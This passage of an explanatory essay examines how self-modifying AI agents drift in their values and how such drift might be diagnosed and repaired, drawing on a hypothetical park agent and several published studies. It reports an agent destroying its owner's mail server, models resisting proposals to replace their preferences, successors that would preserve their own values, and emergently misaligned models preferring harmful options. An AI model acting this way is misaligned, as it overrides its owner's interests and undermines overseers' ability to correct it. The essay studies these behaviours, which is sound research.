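Suppose the park agent often copies itself, and each copy's w differs from the original's by up to 0.02 in either direction. If the original has w at 0.8, its copies will still choose P. But if w is 0.54, where the plans almost tie, the copies may disagree about which plan to follow. The switches between P and Q won't line up with any event or date, and the agent will lose very little from them because the plans are so close.

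Lattimore and Hutter prove a similar result about errors in an agent's discounting. The loss from the agent's changes of plan, judged by its original discounting, is at most the sum of the differences between the discount weights it uses at successive steps, plus the difference between the first weights and the last. Rounding errors therefore do little harm. But Lattimore and Hutter also construct a case in which the loss comes close to this limit and grows with the number of steps, so errors that are harmless over a short life could matter over a long one.

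The best test is to copy the same version many times and compare the copies. Random errors will scatter the copies on both sides of the original, and checking copies against each other removes most of these errors. If twenty copies of an agent at 0.80 all come out at 0.78, the copying process has a bias, which produces coherent drift. If a single agent gives different answers to the same question when nothing has copied or edited it, the error is in how it chooses, and better copying won't fix it.

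### Different values in different situations

The park agent might use a w of 0.8 at the marsh and 0.5 at the visitor centre. Anyone who looked at its decisions in order would think its values were rising and falling all day, although both weights stay the same. To test for this, we can ask the agent to choose between the same two plans in both places and vary the order of the visits. If it always chooses P at the marsh, whatever has happened since its last visit, the place explains the choice.

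*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that living things distinguish good from bad by many separate mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so no single utility function could replace them. This is too strong if taken literally, because a utility function can treat the context as part of the outcome. But such a function might only list what the agent does in each context, which wouldn't help the agent decide whether the context should matter.

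The repair depends on whether the agent considers the circumstance behind the reversals relevant to its choice. An agent that favours wildlife in the breeding season may have good reasons for doing so and need no repair. If the agent considers its location irrelevant to the choice of plan, it has to settle on one weight for both places. Knowing that location caused the reversals doesn't tell it which weight to choose.

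Trouble is most likely when one situation calls on two values at once. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that was caught between obeying its owner and keeping a secret for someone else. It destroyed its own mail server, which its owner then couldn't use either, when it could have asked the other person to change their password. The conflict created the dilemma, but *Agents of Chaos* attributes the extreme choice to a lack of common sense.

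### Gaps that the agent fills as it goes

An agent's values may not settle some choices. Suppose the park agent has no view on whether frogs, birds or bats matter most. When it has to choose, it favours whichever animal comes first in the request, unless its earlier decisions imply an answer. It then receives three requests: frogs or birds, birds or bats, and bats or frogs.

| Order of the requests | Final ranking, best first |
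|---|---|
| Frogs or birds; birds or bats; bats or frogs | Frogs, birds, bats |
| Birds or bats; bats or frogs; frogs or birds | Birds, bats, frogs |
| Bats or frogs; frogs or birds; birds or bats | Bats, frogs, birds |

The agent starts with the same values and receives the same requests each time, but any of the three animals can end up first, depending on the order of the requests. This is called path dependence. Each final ranking is consistent, but if the agent didn't treat its earlier decisions as binding, it would favour frogs over birds, birds over bats and bats over frogs, which is a cycle.

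We can detect this by giving identical copies of the agent the same cases in different orders. Copies whose values merely depend on the situation will agree when they are back in the same situation, but copies that have filled a gap in their values differently will still disagree.

Restoring the original values doesn't solve the problem, because they leave the ranking open. The agent could refer such cases to the trustees, or choose a ranking deliberately before the first request arrives. It can hardly call any of the three rankings an error by its original values, though it may regret having let the ranking depend on the order in which requests arrived.

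### Concepts that stop applying

An agent's goal depends on its ontology, meaning its account of what the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens if the agent replaces that account with a better one. For example, a machine that understands only classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new description of the world may not mention atoms, so it can no longer tell how well it is meeting its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

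In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Most people would say it should still stand at the right-hand end, though one could argue for the fourth cell.

To translate the agent's goal automatically, de Blanc looks for two mappings, one from the new cells to the old and one back, that make each model of the corridor predict the movements and observations in the other as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, the new middle cell was split almost evenly between the old second and third cells, and the new right-hand end corresponded to the old one, so the goal survived.

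Translation would have preserved other goals less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell, translating that goal into the five-cell model and back would have given the second cell a score of 0.85 and the third 0.14. Repeated revisions could blur such a goal further. The search also found several solutions that no small adjustment would improve, so an agent that stopped at the first one might translate the same goal differently on different occasions. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

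When new concepts cause a value change, the change follows a revision in the agent's picture of the world. To check for this cause, we can restore the old picture in a copy of the agent and leave everything else unchanged. If the copy returns to its old choices, the new concepts were responsible. Restoring the old picture would not repair the agent, though, because that picture was wrong. The agent's goal has to be translated into the new concepts, and somebody has to judge whether the translation keeps what mattered about the original.

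### Interference from outside

Someone else may be changing the agent's values, or arranging its circumstances so that it chooses badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), suggests a definition of the second: a system manipulates people when it pushes them towards situations in which they act very badly by their own values. A sponsor could do this to the park agent without changing its program, by holding every meeting at the visitor centre, where the agent gives wildlife less weight.

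Value changes caused by manipulation tend to follow contact with a particular party and benefit that party. Comparing copies of the agent that had the contact with copies that didn't would show whether the contact caused the changes. A good argument from the trustees could also change the agent's values, so this test can identify an influence but can't show that it was illegitimate. The agent can cut off a manipulator and restore its earlier values, but if it still has a different weight for each of two places, the next sponsor can manipulate it in the same way.

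The table gives the main signs of each cause.

| Cause | Pattern | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting by distance | The agent switches to the nearer reward as it approaches | On one day, ask about both immediate and distant rewards | Constant-rate discounting, or commitment in advance |
| Fixed planning horizon | Plans change when something new comes into view | Change only how far ahead the agent plans | Constant-rate discounting, or a fixed end date |
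| Random error | The agent switches between nearly equal options for no apparent reason | Copy one version many times and compare | Checked copies |
| Values that depend on the situation | The same choice returns with the same situation | Vary the situation and the order separately | Decide which situations should matter |
| Gaps in preferences | The result depends on the order of cases | Give identical copies the same cases in different orders | Fill the gap deliberately, or ask someone |
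| New concepts | Changes follow a revision of the agent's world model | Give a copy its old model back | Translate the goal and check the translation |
| Manipulation | Changes follow contact and benefit someone | Compare copies with and without the contact | Cut off the contact and restore the earlier values |

### When the agent has only learned something

An agent can reverse its choices without having any of these faults. Suppose the park agent is about to receive a survey of the new wetland, and there is a 30% chance that the survey will predict drying. P would be worth 2.8 if it does and 8.4 otherwise. The agent still plans to choose P, because its expected value is 0.7 × 8.4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 6.72, compared with 5.0 for Q. The survey then predicts drying, so the agent switches to Q. Later, a better survey corrects the first, and the agent switches back to P. Its w has been 0.8 throughout,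 but an observer who didn't know about the surveys would see a cycle.

One way to tell learning from incoherence is to ask the agent in advance what it would choose after each possible report. If its later choices match its answers, it is following its plan. Another way is to look at how often similar agents reverse, since a single reversal is weak evidence either way. If a hundred such agents each receive their own survey, we should expect about thirty to switch. If all hundred switch whatever their surveys predict, learning can't be the explanation, because if the agent would prefer Q after every possible report, Q would also be better on average, and the agent would never have planned to choose P.

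### Why the symptom does not name the cure

Even when we can rule out learning, the same behaviour may fit several faults. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a woman, Alice, who takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe but turns off and eats at a donut shop on the way. She may have preferred the cafe and given in to temptation. But the donut shop has another branch nearer to where she started, so she may instead have wanted donuts all along and either not known about that branch or liked it less. These were the explanations people gave most often when asked about her route, and the ones a computer model of such choices rated highest. Alice would need a way to avoid temptation in the first case, a map in the second and nothing in the third.

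More observations help only if we assume something about how the person plans. In another test, someone ate at the donut shop two times out of three. The model gave a 59% chance that they really preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people who saw the same choices agreed. A model that left out temptation inferred that they preferred donuts.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. They treat behaviour as coming from a set of values and a planner that turns those values into actions. For any behaviour and any values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values. If the park agent chooses P, it may have a w of 0.8 and plan well, or it may have the opposite values and always pick the worst option by them. These explanations are about equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions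 about what counts as a reasonable value or a planning mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them.

A self-modifying agent may be able to read its own program, which would give it an advantage over an outside observer. If it finds the formula for discounting by distance there, it needn't infer the formula from its choices. But this works only if the program keeps values and planning separate. A program that was trained rather than written might have no clear boundary between them.

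An agent may know the cause of its incoherence and still not know which preference to correct. Suppose it prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P. It can remove the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences.

| Preference reversed | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| P over Q | Q, R, P |
| Q over R | R, P, Q |
| R over P | P, Q, R |

The three repairs are equally small, and each ranks a different plan first. The agent could reverse its weakest preference, but a fault can produce a strong preference as easily as a weak one. To become coherent, the agent must change one of its preferences, but it needs other evidence to find out which one was wrong, such as a record of which preference appeared after the fault.

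The same is true of discounting. If the park agent replaces its formula with a constant rate, multiplying value by 0.9 for each day of delay, it will always wait for the finished hide, since 15 × 0.81 is more than 10. If it multiplies by 0.7 instead, it will always open early. Both rates end the reversals. Strotz asked which constant rate should replace a person's own discounting, but didn't claim to have an answer. For practical reasons, he was inclined to trust people's decisions about the future when none of the dates is close. That would favour finishing the hide, but this judgement about when people think clearly doesn't follow from consistency.

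Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent that can't change its discounting could treat its future selves as players in a game and look for a plan that no single player would want to abandon. They prove that at least one such plan always exists under their assumptions. Their example of the growing reward has two, collecting at the first odd-numbered step and collecting at the first even-numbered step, so the agent's selves would still have to agree on one.

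### Whether an incoherent agent has reason to become coherent

An incoherent agent may not want to be coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists what this would require. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. It must also stand to lose enough from the inconsistency to make fixing it a priority, and must treat that loss as a reason to become coherent.

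Grace questions the last of these. An agent that has paid to trade around a circle of preferences could conclude from those preferences either that it lost money for nothing or that it spent the money well, because each exchange was an improvement.

An inconsistency in an agent's values can spread. Suppose the park agent values a bench exactly as much as one picnic table, but also values a picnic table exactly as much as two benches. It can then treat one bench as equal to two, two as equal to four, and so on, and the inconsistency extends to anything it would exchange for benches. If it is implicitly indifferent between all these things, it is hard to see why it should have more reason to become coherent than to become more confused or to start wanting something new.

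This objection works against the idea that contradictory preferences at a single moment show how to correct them. It has less force when an agent's values change back and forth but are consistent at each stage. The park agent can want to stop giving the dealer permits without deciding which weight is right.

In practice, Grace expects agents that become coherent to stay close to where they started. An agent that would sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. This leaves fewer plausible repairs than logic alone would allow, but a park agent that settles on a weight between 0.5 and 0.8 could still end up with either plan. AI Impacts also argues that coherent agents pursue their goals more forcefully, because they no longer undo their own work. If the park agent settles on the wrong weight,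 it will therefore do more damage than it did while it kept changing its mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that the pressure towards coherence may often be too weak to matter.

### Drift without the symptom

An agent can lose its values without these reversals. If w falls steadily, the park agent switches from P to Q only once, as it would if it learned that the wetland was going to dry out.

Sometimes a change in tastes doesn't even lead to a change of plan. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which a consumer whose tastes change over time makes a plan and never revises it. Someone with fixed tastes could have chosen the same plan, so nobody could detect the change from the consumer's purchases.

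Most of the tests in the table compare an agent with itself in another situation, or with copies that had a different history. These tests are much less useful for detecting a change that affects every copy the same way. Suppose each generation of the park agent passes on a w 0.01 too low. Twenty copies from the thirtieth generation will agree perfectly, wherever they are and whatever order their cases arrive in, and they will all choose Q. Baker's chain of AI successors, each a little less concerned about humans than the last, could be just as consistent. To detect the loss, someone has to compare the latest generation with a record of the first.

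## What experiments with AI systems have found

Several research groups have compared the behavior of language models, or agents built on them, with records of how the same systems behaved before a change. Such an agent's behavior depends partly on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and partly on text the model reads each time it runs, such as instructions, a description of its character and notes from earlier sessions. An agent can easily edit this text, so most of the evidence on self-modification concerns text.

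### Restoring an agent's description of itself

The repair argument assumes that an agent that restores its old values will also return to its old conduct. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested something close to this on an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini. Tallam replaced the agent's original description, which instructed it to reason carefully and acknowledge uncertainty, with one that favoured quick, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then dealt with users who kept rewarding speed and confidence, and it chose which exchanges to store in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place.

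The agent faced five decisions with incomplete information, such as whether to roll out a security patch. A second model scored its answers.

| Description | Memories | Decisive style | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisiveness by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after Tallam reversed the edit. Checking only the description would not have revealed this. Tallam expects a repair to work less well the longer an edit stays in place, because more memories form in that time, but the experiment didn't vary the delay.

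The edit may not have caused all of the 68%. The memories recorded that users wanted speed and confidence, and an agent with its original description might also have become more decisive after reading them. To test this, Tallam would have needed to introduce the same users to an agent whose description never changed.

A follow-up tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, with three runs of each. Instead of using a judge, Tallam measured how much each answer differed in meaning from the unaltered agent's answer to the same task. On average, the restored agents' answers differed 78% and 80% as much as those of agents that still had the edit. This time, the memories were fifty general technical questions and answers, written in advance. The restored agents read nothing that came from the edit, so the remaining difference must be due to the fifty items or to ordinary variation between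 runs. Tallam acknowledged that this pilot couldn't separate a lasting effect from general sensitivity to extra text, and planned a larger study that would also clear the memory.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from the first experiment, which is small. It does give a concrete example of one difficulty for the repair argument. If the park agent restored w to 0.8 but kept a notebook of visitors' requests that it had compiled when w was 0.5, it might still favour visitors.

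### Agents that rewrite their own values

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, the agents did the editing themselves. The researchers gave agents built on Claude Opus 5 a contest problem that requires a program to draw a polygon under certain constraints. Each agent worked through 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes and kept only what it had saved in files between sessions.

The researchers tested six versions of a short text that the agent read at the start of every session. Four versions stated values from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The "openness" version, for example, favoured bold changes, and the "conservation" version favoured proven methods. The fifth was irrelevant text of similar length, and the sixth told the agent that it had no values. The researchers ran each version ten times with the text fixed and ten times with the agent free to revise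 it. The table gives the average final scores.

| Starting statement | Fixed | Open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst averages shrank from about 60,400 points to about 20,400. Only the fall for openness (p = 0.009) and the rise for conservation (p = 0.045) were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a strict correction for six comparisons.

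The revised statements mostly became specific to the task and grew to several times their original length, which suggests a mundane explanation for the narrowing. An agent that starts each session afresh may have used its value statement as another place to leave itself advice about polygons, and agents working on the same problem would leave similar advice. The scores can't be used to distinguish this from the agents coming to want similar things. Giving the revised statements to agents with a different task could test this, since advice about polygons would be useless there but a taste for bold changes should carry over. The researchers didn't try this.

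If the statements were the agents' final values, the results would be evidence against goal preservation, because the agents changed the statements freely. But an agent that mainly wanted a high score would also rewrite any statement that got in the way, and doing so would protect its real goal.

### Drift over repeated conversations

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, measured how often values change when nobody sets out to change them. They created about 1,200 personas from answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from "survival" (a concern with security) to self-expression. Three models played these personas in 3,895 conversations about topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, the model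 summarised how the discussion had affected the persona's values, then read that summary before the next conversation.

Another model judged which values each persona expressed. Under the strict rule, a persona assigned traditional values had departed from them if it came across as balanced. Under the lenient rule, this did not count as a departure. A persona was counted as having drifted if its position over its whole history differed from its position in its first two conversations.

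| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start (strict) | Drifted (strict) | Drifted (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The drift rates are probably too low because the evidence for a persona's final values overlaps with the evidence for its initial ones. Final values were judged from the whole history, which includes the first two conversations, used to judge initial values. Personas had only about six conversations on average, so the overlap is roughly a third of the history. Even so, far more personas failed to express their assigned values at the start than lost them later.

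Across the whole population, the share of personas that were both traditional and survival-oriented rose from 10.3% of assigned profiles to 18.4% of final ones with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. The share balanced on both scales fell from 19.8% to 13.0%, 7.7% and 6.6%, respectively. Because these shifts are measured from the assigned profiles, they include both the initial failure to match those profiles and any later drift.

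This affects which record should serve as the standard for repairing an agent's values. If someone had used each persona's first conversations as that record, nearly every persona would have passed a later check, although more than half had never expressed the values they were supposed to have. Comparing personas with each other would not have exposed the problem either, since many of the errors were in the same direction.

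Losses were much larger when agents rewrote their own instructions. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Gemini 3.6 Flash fifty tasks that required asking the user for missing details, then fifty with every detail present and a penalty for needless questions. One method, which rewrites part of the agent's instructions, gained 15.5 percentage points on the first kind of task and lost 13.0 of those points after the second.

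Another method accepted an edit only if it improved results on the current tasks. With this method, the agent lost nothing in this series, but in a different one it lost about 4 points on the first tasks it had learned. Checking edits against current tasks can't protect what the agent learned earlier, for the same reason that comparing each version of Gandhi with the one before can't protect his pacifism. Chen and colleagues measured skills, not values, and nobody knows whether an agent's values would degrade as quickly.

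### Contradictory preferences and stepping back

An older experiment, in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models would remove inconsistencies in their preferences. The paper was motivated by a worry about long tasks, which an agent can do well only if it is good at dropping an approach that isn't working and reconsidering the aim behind it. But an agent that reconsiders every level of its plans may eventually reconsider its highest aims, and drop any that don't survive inspection.

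To study stepping back, researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring, but chose equations for which this wouldn't work. They interrupted each solution at intervals and asked the model whether to change method. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it changed method, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

The researchers then asked each model to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, and looked for cycles in its choices. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When shown a cycle, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under six different wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

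Lucassen and colleagues conclude that stepping back and "preference instability", by which they mean a readiness to revise one's preferences on examining them, both increase with scale and capability. GPT-4's preferences were more stable than the other model's in the ordinary sense, since they contradicted each other less. A third test, in which models had to learn which of three levers gave the highest reward, showed no obvious trend. Two models, both now long out of date, are also too few to establish one.

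The result for cards partly answers Grace's doubt about whether an incoherent agent has any reason to become coherent, since GPT-4 behaved as if it had one. But a player wants cards in order to win, so preferences among them that form a cycle are a mistake about means. GPT-4 might not have been as quick to revise something it wanted for its own sake.

### Whether models notice that they have changed

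An agent can regret a change only if it can tell that it has changed. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned copies of three sizes of GPT-4.1, some on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Both kinds of training are known to make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the copies on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they tested how harmful the models' answers were, which options the models said they preferred, and how the models rated themselves. The table gives the trivia models' average scores from 0 to 1. The original models scored close to zero.

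| Measure | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Preference for harmful options | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The self-ratings rose and fell with the training, although the prompts contained no examples of what the models had done. Across 15 models, the self-ratings correlated with behaviour at 0.79.

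After the corrective training, however, the models' self-ratings improved much more than their behaviour. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the behaviour score counts only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. The largest model's behaviour score mostly recovered, to 0.18, and the two smaller models account for most of the gap between self-ratings and behaviour. An agent that used such self-ratings to decide when its repair was complete would stop too early.

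The altered models also described themselves as harmful while preferring the harmful options. They could apparently recognise what they had become without minding it, as the second view would lead us to expect. The training may also have taught them to play a villain, and they may have answered every question in character.

A model can report its own behaviour accurately without examining itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models to predict their own behaviour. On one test the models' reports became more accurate, but so did predictions based on the average behaviour of a pool of models, because the training had made each model more typical. A test of whether an agent has detected its own drift needs a similar comparison.

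### Whether models object to a proposed change

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, found that a model's objections depend on what it takes itself to be. They trained copies of five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues each. Each copy's dialogues defined "I" as the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences, and contained no wishes or value judgements.

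Each copy then considered proposals from a maintainer to end one of these things and leave the others alone. Copies that identified with their preferences rejected replacing them 24 percentage points more often than the untrained models did, and copies that identified with their goal rejected replacing it 8 points more often. Most copies became more willing to give up things they didn't identify with.

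In the usual argument for goal preservation, such resistance comes from an agent's goals, but here it increased after training on descriptions of the self that didn't mention goals. A self-modifying agent could presumably weaken its own resistance by rewriting its description of what it is.

The untrained models also showed some sign of goal preservation. When they had to configure a successor and would be the last holder of their preferences, they chose a successor with the same preferences in 98% of responses. But when asked whom the successor should follow, they chose the operator over themselves in 96%. The answers evidently depend heavily on the options. The choices were hypothetical and came from a fixed list, and Hao and Ho note that no model had the chance to act on them.

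### What the agents did not change

The agents in these experiments changed themselves only by changing text. Researchers made any changes to weights, so the experiments did not include the kind of self-modification that most of the theory is about, in which an agent chooses to alter its own weights.

Experiments in which an agent edits a written statement of its values probably make repair look easier than it would be for an agent that edits its own weights. When only the statement changes, the agent still evaluates the edits using its original weights. An agent that edited its weights would also change how it evaluates the edits.

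It is also unclear how far the experiments measured values. *Value Drifts* (2025), which traces how training changes a model's values, distinguishes them from "stances", the positions a model takes in reply to particular prompts. Researchers can observe only the stances. A written statement of values sometimes affects how an agent behaves. In the polygon task, every openness agent ended with a flexible search method, and every conservation agent kept to a more restricted one. But the same two statements led to similar scores on Claude Haiku, a weaker model, and Tallam's restored agent often acted against the description it was reading.

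### What a test of regret would have to measure

At most, these researchers asked models what they are like now or whether they would accept a future change. None asked an altered model whether its own alteration should have happened, so the experiments give no direct evidence about regret.

In a direct test, researchers would first have to establish that an agent's values had changed, by giving it the same choices before and after the change. They would also need to run an unaltered agent repeatedly to see how much its choices vary anyway. Before the change, they would ask the agent whether it approved. Afterwards, they would ask whether the change should have happened and, separately, what the agent now prefers.

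The wording of such a question could by itself easily prompt a language model to express regret, since the model may say whatever seems fitting for an agent that has just learned of a fault. Asking the same question of agents with different histories would address this. For the park agent, four histories would be enough to start with.

| History | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| A fault lowers w, and the trustees' rule survives | Regret |
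| A fault lowers w and erases the rule | No regret |
| The trustees lower w | No regret |
| A fault lowers w and erases the rule, then w returns to 0.8 | Regret about the fall |

Suppose 60 of 100 agents with the first history express regret, as do 50 of 100 with the second. Then the surviving rule accounts for only 10 of the 60 percentage points, and the question may account for the other 50.

The agent's statements alone wouldn't be enough. The researchers should also let the agent restore its old weight when doing so means giving up points, such as the 0.5 points a year that the park agent loses by going back to plan P. They should then check whether its old behavior returns too, once with its memories intact and once without them. Goertzel's proposed test, which damages a value and times its recovery, would cover this last step, but an agent could pass it without regretting anything.
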